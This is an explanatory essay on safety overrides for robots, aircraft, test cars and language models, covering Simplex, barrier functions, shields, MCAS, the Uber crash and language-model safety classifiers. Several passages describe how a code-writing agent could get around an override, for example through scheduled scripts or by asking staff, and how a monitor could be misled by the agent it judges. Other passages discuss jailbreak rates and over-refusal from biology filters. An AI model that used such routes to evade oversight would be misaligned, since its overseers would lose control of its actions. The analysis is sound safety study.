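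The experiments used five simulated tasks. Box Push is a small version of Sokoban with three boxes. In DoorKey, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In Fetch, it has to move a robot arm with seven joints around obstacles. The other two are a maze and a navigation task with continuous movement. The scores below are average returns, which penalize time spent planning and acting, so numbers closer to zero are better.

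| Task | Learned arbiter | Reflex only | Best fixed planning depth | Share of choices given to the reflex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | −24.3 | −133.0 | −44.7 | 44.4% |
| DoorKey | −25.1 | −135.2 | −27.2 | 23.8% |
| Fetch | −12.2 | −132.4 | −30.0 | 77.0% |
| Maze | −19.3 | −56.2 | −24.5 | 51.1% |
| Navigation | −39.6 | −140.8 | −41.2 | 20.0% |

The arbiter beat every fixed strategy in all five tasks, though only narrowly in DoorKey and Navigation. The comparison doesn't include a simple hand-written rule, such as planning whenever uncertainty passes a threshold, so it doesn't show that the arbiter had to be learned.

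The 77% figure for the robot arm is a share of choices, not of movements, and a plan controls many movements while a reflex controls only one. If every plan were ten steps long, 77 reflexes and 23 plans would make 307 movements, and the reflex would have controlled only a quarter of them. Still, the reflex alone did very badly on this task, and the planner alone took more than twice as long as the combination.

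Box Push is the only task in which some mistakes cannot be undone. In this task, the arbiter used the reflex for 44% of its choices and the longest plans for the rest, never a short or medium plan. Labiosa and Hanna infer that it learned to avoid reflexes and short plans where an error would be fatal. The scores support this inference, but Labiosa and Hanna did not directly measure which positions the arbiter treated as dangerous.

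The arbiter also called the planner less often when planning used more resources. When the results of actions were made slightly random, the reflex's share rose from about 45% to 70%, because long plans went wrong partway through. In another experiment, the reflex kept learning from the planner's choices, as MuZero's policy learns from its search, and the arbiter gradually stopped calling the planner.

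These results come from favourable conditions. The planner had a perfect model of each task, nothing else moved while it planned, and no other agents were present.

### Robots with a slow model and a fast one

Several companies now divide robot control in a similar way. Figure's Helix and NVIDIA's GR00T pair a large vision-language model, which interprets images and instructions, with a faster network that controls the motors. Labiosa and Hanna mention a related arrangement in Google's Gemini Robotics, where a small, fast model runs on the robot and a larger, slower one runs in a data centre.

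These designs resemble Gat's layers more than Labiosa and Hanna's arbiter, because the slow model and the motor network can work at the same time. The slow model interprets the task, and the motor network acts on the latest interpretation. If the slow model updated five times a second and the motor network a hundred times, the robot would issue twenty motor commands for each update. The robot stays responsive, but if someone moves the cup it is reaching for or tells it to stop, the motor network may briefly keep acting on an outdated interpretation. The slow model need not be a planner, since it can recognise which cup a person means without comparing courses of action.

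In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun proposes a design with an explicit choice between reacting and planning. In Mode 1, a policy maps perception directly to action. In Mode 2, the agent uses a learned world model to predict the results of several possible actions and picks the sequence with the lowest predicted cost. Mode 2's results can then train the Mode 1 policy, so that a skill that first required planning becomes a reflex. The world model would also work at several levels of detail, since precise predictions are useful for the next moment but become unreliable over longer periods.

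### When the estimate of uncertainty is wrong

In the earlier example, the reflex erred 10% of the time and the planner 2%. Suppose the arbiter wrongly estimates that the reflex also errs only 2% of the time. Planning then appears to gain nothing, so the agent always reacts, however much is at stake. If each mistake carries a loss of 10, always reacting loses 0.3 more per decision than planning would. If each mistake carries a loss of 1,000, it loses 79.5 more. The opposite error, planning when the reflex would have done just as well, loses only 0.5, the penalty for planning. A designer who doubts the estimate should therefore lean towards planning when mistakes are serious and there is time to think, but if a pedestrian steps into the road, the delay may do the most harm.

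Labiosa and Hanna trained versions of their arbiter without an uncertainty score. In Box Push, the return fell from −24.3 to −73.9, which is worse than always making a medium-length plan. In DoorKey, Maze and Navigation, the arbiter also did no better than the best fixed planning depth. It kept a clear advantage only on the robot arm. They did not test a misleading score, which could do more damage than a missing one because the arbiter would have learned to rely on it. The score could mislead the arbiter if all four networks learned the same mistake from the same examples, because their predictions would match but be wrong.

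When the food loses its value, the well-trained rat's stored estimate is out of date but no less certain, so by Daw's rule the habit stays in control. An artificial agent that arbitrates by uncertainty could be hard to redirect for the same reason. If its owner changes the goal, the reflex for the old goal may still have a high confidence score because the surroundings look familiar. A designer can reduce this risk by making the agent deliberate whenever it receives a new instruction, whatever the uncertainty score.

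An arbiter can also watch results instead of relying on confidence. Alfred gave up on a door and tried the next one when a time limit ran out. In Labiosa and Hanna's experiments, the history of recent choices and progress mattered even more on average than the uncertainty score, and removing it lowered the return in Box Push to −110.7. But the arbiter can detect a lack of progress only after the agent has acted, which may be too late if the first wrong push has trapped a box. Watching results also doesn't help if the arbiter has stopped working, as the Remote Agent's executive did.

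## What an override is and when it can guarantee safety

An override acts on a choice that a controller or a person has already made, whereas an arbiter like Labiosa and Hanna's acts before anything has chosen the next action. A designer can therefore put a simple override behind a controller that nobody fully understands, and sometimes prove that the combination will avoid a given kind of harm. Control engineers know fairly precisely what such a proof requires. Braking robots and water tanks can meet these requirements, but agents that write code or deal with people mostly can't.

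### Arbitration, advice and penalties

Overriding is only one way to arbitrate. Labiosa and Hanna's design, for example, has no way to block the seventh step of a ten-step plan if that step has become a bad idea.

An override takes over the decision, whereas advice leaves it with the pilot or agent already in control. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes aircraft systems of both kinds. When the ground-collision system on a military jet predicts a crash, it automatically rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up. The traffic-collision system on airliners warns the pilot and recommends a manoeuvre, but the pilot still has to fly it.

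A penalty works through training, by making an agent less likely to choose an action. *SAAP*, a design for a general agent that its creators announced on an AI safety forum, describes its safety rules as hard boundaries but writes them as a penalty:

L_total = L_task + λ × L_axiom, with λ → ∞

L_task measures how badly the agent does its task, and L_axiom measures how badly it breaks the rules. A huge λ heavily penalizes every violation in the training examples. But the loss applies only during training, so it can't block a violation in a situation that the examples didn't cover. The design does include one real override, which stops the agent and passes the decision to a person when a conflict between rules is unavoidable. Its creators project that the agent would run 50% to 70% slower in high-risk operations and consider this necessary for safety, but a slower agent can still break a rule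 that only a penalty enforces.

### Kinds of override

Overrides differ in what overrules what, what they do to the action, what triggers them, and whether someone wrote the rule or training produced it. The table classifies some examples, most of them from earlier sections, though the hot cup example is hypothetical.

| Override | Direction | Act | Trigger | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen's halt signal | Reflex over higher layers | Halt | Object directly ahead | Fixed |
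| Cautious moves in Leela's chess network | Learned preference over look-ahead | Replace | Usually a move that gives up a piece | Learned |
| A robot's planner stops it from dropping a hot cup before it reaches the table | Deliberator over reflex | Block | Forecast of a spill | Either |
| Command that disables the Remote Agent | Person over the whole agent | Halt | Command from Earth | Fixed |
| Ground-collision system on a jet | Machine over person | Replace | Forecast of a crash | Fixed |

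Which layer can override the other matters most for people's power to stop an agent. If the deliberator can suppress a reflex in order to save a cup of tea, someone has to make sure that it can't also suppress the stop button. The command for disabling the Remote Agent, for example, did not need the agent's cooperation.

Blocking an action leaves the agent to find another one, so it interferes less than replacing the action or halting the agent. The effect of a halt depends on the machine, since a halted trolley stays where it is but an aircraft has to keep flying.

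A fixed rule helps people predict an agent even if its planner is opaque, because they know some things the agent will not do. A learned rule may cover cases that nobody thought to write down, but people then have to test the override as well as the agent. Neither kind of rule gives the agent a new goal, so an override does little to help people redirect it.

### The Simplex architecture

Simplex, the best-known design for overriding an untrusted controller, is a software architecture that lets engineers install new code while a plant runs, even if the code has faults. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) present it as an answer to a problem at a plant where the line manager refused to install a research department's process improvement because the last change to the control code had shut down production.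 They demonstrated Simplex by having a computer balance an upside-down pendulum and inviting the audience to put any bugs they liked into the control program. The bugs could not make the control worse than it had been before.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting problem. Engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct, but they can't prove the same of a fast one. They allow the fast program to rearrange the list but not to add, delete or alter items. A checker then goes through the result once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct no matter who wrote the fast program.

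This works because it is easy to check whether a list is in order. Nobody can check a steering command in the same way, since there may be no telling whether it is the right one. Simplex asks an easier question, which is whether the system could still recover after carrying the command out:

1. An untrusted controller proposes an action. It may be a complicated program, a trained network or a person.
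2. A monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. If that state is in the safe set, meaning that a simple, trusted controller could still prevent harm from there, the system carries out the action, even if it is a poor one.
4. Otherwise the trusted controller, called the fallback controller, takes over.

One of Sha's untrusted controllers is a hospital patient who can press a button for more morphine. The pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button. Another example is the Boeing 777, with a sophisticated control program and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the first program, the aircraft is supposed to stay within the conditions the second can handle. The 747's laws are "simple" in the sense that engineers had relied on them for over 25 years and understood them well. Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation from Sha's group, presents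 Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof shows that a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it. If the monitor lets an action through, every state the action could lead to is in the safe set. If the monitor blocks the action, the fallback controller acts instead, and by definition it can keep the system in the safe set. The next state is therefore in the safe set in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

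The argument makes no assumption about how the untrusted controller chooses, so it holds even if that controller is careless or malicious. But the monitor must act early, because a state can be harmless now and still lie outside the safe set. For example, a car heading for a cliff is outside the safe set once it can no longer stop before the edge.

Suppose that a robot is driving at 2 m/s towards a wall, its brakes slow it by 4 m/s², and they take effect 0.1 seconds after the monitor triggers them. At speed v, with braking b and delay t, it needs a distance of

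v²/2b + vt = 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 m

The monitor must override the planner while at least 0.7 m remains. If it checks the distance only every 0.05 seconds, the robot covers another 0.1 m between checks, so the monitor has to act on any reading below 0.8 m. A slower robot can go closer, since at 1 m/s it needs only 0.225 m. The safe set therefore consists of combinations of speed and distance.

Suppose that the sensor can be wrong by 0.3 m, and ignore the gap between checks. If it reads 0.7 m when the wall is 0.4 m away, the robot travels 0.2 m before the brakes take effect, has 0.2 m left to brake in, and hits the wall at about 1.5 m/s. The designer can prevent this by triggering the brakes at a reading of 1.0 m. But when the sensor is wrong by 0.3 m in the other direction, the robot will brake 1.3 m from the wall, almost twice as far away as it needs to. A margin can therefore guarantee safety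 only if the sensor's error has a known limit, and even then it causes some unnecessary stops.

The guarantee also does not cover finishing the task, since a robot can avoid hitting walls by never moving. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this distinction to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who in 1977 separated safety (bad things do not happen) from liveness (good things eventually do).

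### Changing an action as little as possible

A Simplex monitor switches from one controller to the other all at once. A control barrier function allows a gentler override. It is a function h of the system's state that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside. The controller may take any action that satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant in the simplest version. Safety can run down, but more and more slowly as less of it remains.

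For a robot that can change its speed instantly, h could be its distance from a line it must not cross. If α is 2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s from one metre away, 1 m/s from half a metre, and 0.2 m/s from ten centimetres. It can get arbitrarily close to the line but never reaches it. Ames and colleagues note that some earlier methods in effect required h never to decrease, which would have stopped this robot from approaching the line at all.

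The override then picks the permitted action closest to the planner's choice. Half a metre from the line, it leaves a planned speed of 0.8 m/s unchanged and reduces 1.5 m/s to 1 m/s. If an error carries the robot over the line, h becomes negative, and the same inequality forces the robot to move back.

The robot's brakes may be too weak to slow it as fast as this rule requires. Ames and colleagues avoid this problem by computing h as the smallest clearance the system would reach if it began a fallback manoeuvre now. When the robot that brakes at 4 m/s² is driving at 2 m/s, h is its distance from the wall minus 0.7 m. The safe set is then the same as in the Simplex example.

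Singletary and colleagues put a related method on a modified F-16 fighter in September 2024. Their system, Guardrails, blends two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command

Inside the safe set, λ = e^(−βh), where β is a constant that sets how early the fallback begins to affect the command. With β = 1, the fallback contributes 5% of the command when h is 3, 37% when h is 1, and all of it when h reaches zero. The fallback was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which takes the aircraft away from a forbidden area.

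In five flights, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Guardrails kept the aircraft within its altitude and position limits in all 14 tests. To limit the g-force, the team had simply capped the command, but the measured force still exceeded the limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft's response is more complicated than the team's model. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. A stronger fallback would have reduced the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control. Singletary runs a company that develops such systems. The tests used a human pilot, so they don't show how well Guardrails would work with an AI pilot.

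### Shields for agents that learn

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it does not know, and some of these actions may be dangerous. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) protect such agents with an override called a shield. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before each choice, or it can check the chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe.

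A program computes the shield in advance by treating safety as a game between the agent and its environment. The agent picks an action, and the environment can respond with any result that a rough model of the world allows, including the most harmful. The safe set consists of the states from which the agent can always avoid harm. The shield permits an action only if every possible result is in that set. At least one permitted action always exists, so no separate fallback controller is needed.

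In one example, an agent controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it can add as much as 6 litres before the agent can close it again, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The agent is trying to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, but the shield works without that information.

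Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in simulation on a robot in small grid worlds, a self-driving car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. The shielded agents obeyed their safety rules, performed at least as well as agents without shields, and usually learned faster. The car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. In one grid world, they also replaced the shield with large penalties for unsafe actions, and that agent never reached the best score.

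The shield has to stay on after training because the agent may still choose unsafe actions. In one training method, an unsafe action receives the reward for the safe action that replaced it, so the agent doesn't learn to avoid the unsafe one. A later section covers what agents learn from being overridden.

The guarantee also depends on the model. If the environment does something the model rules out, the game counts as won and the guarantee no longer applies. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method and argue that it is unavoidable. A strict shield must also forbid any action that could lead to harm, however unlikely, which can leave the agent with few permitted actions in an uncertain world. Later work addresses both problems. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) covers adaptive shields, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety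 in MDPs* (2026) replaces the certain guarantee with a probabilistic one, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines probabilistic shields with a learned model of the environment.

### What the guarantee requires

Simplex, barrier functions and shields all rest on the same premises:

1. The monitor senses the state correctly, or within a known error.
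2. Its model covers everything that an action could lead to.
3. The fallback is safe and starts in time.
4. The agent has no way to act that bypasses the override.

A robot can fail to meet any of these premises. On a wet floor that halves its braking, the robot in the example needs 1.2 m to stop. If the monitor still triggers the brakes only when 0.7 m remains, the robot hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s. But engineers can measure how slippery floors get. These premises are much harder to satisfy for a general agent, such as a language model that manages a company's servers and answers its customers.

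Sha and colleagues assume in their 1995 report that the monitor can observe the state of the plant. A monitor can read every command that the server agent issues, but whether a command does harm may depend on facts that the command doesn't contain. Deleting a file is harmless if another copy exists. Advice to skip a meal is harmless to most customers but can harm one with diabetes.

The model is a bigger obstacle. For the robot, harm is contact with a wall, and one formula predicts it. For the server agent, someone has to define harm, including things like misleading a customer or exposing private data, and then predict which actions cause it. It can be hard to foresee a program's effects without running it, and a message to a person could lead to almost anything. An override whose model included all these possibilities would block nearly every message, but leaving some out would void the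 guarantee.

Stopping is often a poor fallback too. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable, and one that stops replying to a person in crisis may do serious harm. Software sometimes offers a better fallback. Many databases can undo an unfinished group of changes, for example, though nobody can undo an email that a customer has read.

Sha and colleagues made the fourth premise hold by routing all of a module's communication with the rest of the system through its safety unit. But an agent that writes code can create new routes around such a unit. It can save a script that another program runs overnight, or ask an employee to do something that the override would have blocked. A monitor that checks only the command to save the file would miss what the script does when it runs.

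An override can still guarantee narrow rules, such as a rule that the agent may spend no more than £100 a week. The state is a single number, the model is addition, and blocking a payment usually leaves things as they were. If every payment has to go through one account, the agent cannot break the rule, however capable it is. Code that the agent writes can also go through a check like the one in Sha's sorting example, where the code runs in isolation and a trusted program inspects the output before anyone uses it. These checks are useful, but they guarantee only a spending limit or a correct list, and an agent can do a lot of damage without violating either.

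### A veto before deliberation

Some contributors to AI safety forums want an override that acts before thought, as instinct seems to in people. In one proposal, several language-model agents deliberate and suggest actions, while a separate layer in firmware (software built into the hardware) can veto them. This layer includes a short list of prohibitions that the agent is supposed to check before any deliberation. For example, the list requires a hard stop whenever human death is more than 65% likely and an immediate halt when a human gives a designated command.

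The proposal shares with Simplex the sound idea that the part that suggests actions should not also judge them. The stop command is also a true reflex, because the hardware cuts off the motors when a signal arrives, without using any prediction or the agent's reasoning.

The rule about death is different because it depends on a forecast. Someone or something has to propose an action, and a world model has to predict its consequences, before there is a probability to compare with 65%. The check therefore can't come before deliberation, and it isn't a reflex. A trained network could quickly guess the probability in a single pass, but that would be a learned response, with the errors and openness to manipulation that the proposal is meant to eliminate. According to the proposal, nobody can talk a threshold comparison into a different answer. That is true, but the probability being compared can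 still be manipulated, because it might rest on a misleading description from the part of the agent being judged.

The rule's threshold lets through some dangerous actions and blocks some that would reduce the risk of death. The rule allows an action with a 60% chance of killing someone. It also allows five actions in a row that each carry an independent 20% risk, although together they are 67% likely to cause a death. Yet it would stop a surgical robot from operating on a patient who has a 70% chance of dying with the operation and a 90% chance without it. To allow the operation, the veto would have to compare the likely results of operating and not operating, which is planning.

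A lower threshold would catch more dangerous actions, but it would also stop more operations like this one, and a hard stop during surgery could kill the patient. The author accepts that the prohibitions might contain errors nobody could correct, and prefers a "safely wrong" system to one that people can update unsafely. That preference makes sense only where refusing and stopping are safe. Where they aren't, the stop command can still be a reflex, but the forecast needs its own model, time to run and a measured error rate, like any other deliberator.

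## Overrides in service: aircraft, a test car and language models

Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), an override that takes control from the pilot when it predicts that the jet is about to hit the ground. It has saved lives. Another automatic system, on the Boeing 737 MAX, helped cause two airliner crashes. Uber had switched off one override in a test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, and had built in another that delayed braking. Companies now run overrides beside language models, and some publish how often these overrides interrupt harmless requests.

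### Auto GCAS

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), these accidents account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain to decide when to roll level and pull up. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a fixed minimum altitude would interrupt them constantly. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, lists as one of the design rules that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision, so it waits until almost the last moment.

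The formula for the braking robot in the previous section gives a rough estimate of when that moment comes. Suppose a jet is losing height at 150 m/s, needs one second to roll level, and can then reduce its rate of descent by 40 m/s every second. It needs 150²/80 + 150 = 431 m to recover. At 50 m/s, it needs only 81 m. These figures are invented, but they show why the trigger has to depend on speed and direction as well as height.

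Waiting also makes the trigger more accurate, because a pilot who has seen the ground will normally have pulled up earlier. If the jet is still diving at the last moment, the pilot probably hasn't noticed the danger or can't respond. In the first rescue, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes another rescue, in which a trainee had lost consciousness under high g-forces.

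Defence Blog reports that the system needs no action from the pilot to work, but that the pilot can override it. It can therefore make a necessary manoeuvre when the pilot is unconscious, and a conscious pilot can cancel a mistaken one.

The latest official count of Auto GCAS rescues is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system. An earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the last rescue in July 2020. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* gives a higher total of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. AFRL also states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground, but this is a claim about capability, not a measured result. The rescue counts also don't show how often the system pulled up needlessly. Aviation Week's *U.S.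 Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin installing the system on two of its own jet types, so the Navy evidently considers the record good enough.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Albright (2019) writes that they made the plane unstable in some rare conditions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) because it wanted to avoid a new type certificate and extra pilot training. When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) was high, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

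The aircraft had two sensors for the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, the one it was using on Lion Air flight 610 gave falsely high readings. Soon after take-off from Jakarta, when the crew had retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain used a switch on his control column to tilt the tail back, which interrupted MCAS for a few seconds, but it started again because the reading was still high. This happened more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the nose dropped further. The jet hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, and all 189 people on board died.

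On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa, and MCAS again pushed the nose down. Boeing had already told airlines how to shut the system off. The crew switched off the motor that moves the tail, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back by hand. They switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

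Indonesia's investigators attributed the Lion Air crash to several causes. Bellamy (2019) reports that their 89 findings cover the misaligned sensor, gaps in pilots' training and reporting, the design of MCAS, and weak oversight of its certification. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing had followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. Boeing had also not examined repeated false activations, and had rated the hazard only as "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

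In 2019, Boeing announced changes to the sensor system, crew manuals and pilot training (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2019). The US Federal Aviation Administration approved the final redesign in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once for each high reading, and it cannot tilt the tail further than the pilots can counteract with the control column. Comparing the sensors makes a false activation less likely, while the limits on repeated activation and tail movement reduce the harm if one still happens, for example because both sensors are wrong in the same way.

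### The Tempe crash

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group tested self-driving cars on public roads with an operator in the driver's seat. On 18 March 2018, one of them hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

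| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown object, which the software treats as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | About 44.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classifies her as a stationary bicycle, then as one moving along the next lane |
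| 1.5 | 43.8 | The software detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The software predicts a bicycle fully in the car's path, steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

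The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software predicted her movements badly. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not infer that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It began when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or a faster build-up of braking than 5 m/s³. The software then held off braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. After the delay, the car would brake up to its limits only if that could prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alarm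 and slowed gradually, because the designers had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

Uber had some reason for its concern. A car that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind, and in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though sudden braking was not necessarily the cause. But action suppression was itself an override that blocked emergency braking to prevent false alarms, at a point when a real hazard left no time for delay.

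The delay probably mattered less than the earlier errors. The car travelled about 22 m in the last 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. The maximum deceleration possible on that road, about 9 m/s², would have stopped the car just short of the pedestrian, but only if the brakes had taken full effect instantly. A correct prediction 4 seconds before impact would have left enough time to brake gently.

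The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In a simulation by Volvo that assumed perfect sensors, this system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her path, because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. This override was off because Uber and Volvo considered it incompatible with Uber's system, since the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to choose between two braking commands.

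That left the operator as the main safeguard. She looked away from the road for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for not guarding against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash.

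After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when the object is reclassified, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when that can't prevent a collision. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available in automated mode. According to Fortune, Uber claimed the new software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### Classifiers beside language models

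Developers run classifiers alongside some language models to detect dangerous requests or answers. A classifier is a model that sorts its input into categories, here "allow" and "block". A separate classifier can stop an answer that the refusals a language model learned in training did not prevent.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes two versions of such a system. The company trained the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules. The first version, from 2025, reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It refused 0.38% more harmless requests than the model did without it, an increase that Anthropic found was not statistically significant. It also added an estimated 23.7% to computing costs. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the researchers based this estimate on how much text each classifier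 would process in 1,000 exchanges from real use.

The 2026 version works in two stages:

1. A probe reads the language model's internal activations during every exchange. It costs little because the model has already computed them.
2. If the probe flags an exchange, a larger classifier examines the request and the answer together. The system combines its result with the probe's to decide whether to block.

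The first stage can raise many false alarms because the exchanges it flags are only passed to a larger classifier, not refused outright. The United Nations University reports that the first stage flags about 5.5% of exchanges, while Anthropic gives a final refusal rate of 0.05% for harmless requests over a month of real use. If the larger classifier needed 20% as much computation as the model's own answer, for example, running it on every exchange would add 20%, but running it on 5.5% of them would add only 1.1%. Anthropic estimates that the system actually adds about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the peer-reviewed paper on the system, reports that it needs one fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that examines every exchange in full.

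When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company accepted many false alarms so that people could use the model for other work. The company judged that misuse of the model's biological knowledge could be catastrophic, and a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. An update in August reduced the safeguards' interventions by about 85%. That figure comes from Anthropic and describes average traffic, so it doesn't show how often people in a particular field meet a false alarm.

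When the system blocks a question to Fable 5, it usually passes the question to a less capable model, tells the user, and labels the reply, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement in which some requests that detectors flag as cybersecurity risks go to GPT-5.2.

Users cannot switch the classifiers off. On Fable 5 they can turn off the automatic change of model, but a blocked request then pauses the conversation. The developer decides who gets looser limits. OpenAI, for example, reduces classifier refusals for security professionals it has vetted. The F-16 has the opposite arrangement, and the difference is justified because the pilot wants to avoid the crash as much as the designers do, while the user of a language model may be the person the classifier is meant to stop.

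Fortune (2026) reported that one of Fable 5's safeguards would weaken the model's answers to some requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After protests, the company apologised and made the safeguard visible, as Willison (2026) notes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. A user who doesn't know about an override can't tell its effects from an ordinary mistake. The Lion Air crew had the same problem in a far more dangerous setting, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

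### False alarms and missed hazards

The table compares the four cases, using the original version of MCAS and the Uber software at the time of the crash.

| Case | Quality of the trigger | Fallback | Who can cancel it | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Good: predicts a specific crash from flight path and terrain | Roll level and pull up | The pilot | An interrupted manoeuvre |
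| MCAS | Poor: one sensor, with no cross-check | Push the nose down, repeatedly | The pilots, if they recognise the fault and act quickly | Possible loss of the aircraft |
| Uber's test car | Poor: each new classification erased the object's history | Wait a second, then brake only if that would prevent the crash | The operator, who got no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact | Sudden braking or swerving |
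| Language-model classifiers | Good on average, less precise in fields such as biology | Refuse, or hand over to a weaker model | The developer, not the user | Lost or poorer help |

Every override with an imperfect trigger must trade false alarms against missed hazards. Let p be the probability that a hazard is real, M the harm from missing it and F the harm from a false alarm. If acting would prevent the harm, the override should act when

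p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

If a missed hazard is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the override should act at any probability above 0.1%. This is the logic behind Anthropic's broad biology filter, and it also shows what went wrong with MCAS. Boeing in effect assumed that a false activation would do little harm, because it expected pilots to correct one within seconds. But a false activation could kill everyone on board, which is about as bad as the worst stall that MCAS was there to prevent.

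The rule assumes that the override has to decide now. Waiting can improve the estimate of p, but it is useful only if the fallback will still work at the end of the delay. Auto GCAS waits for as long as its fallback can still save the aircraft. Uber's software began its one-second wait when a normal stop was already impossible.

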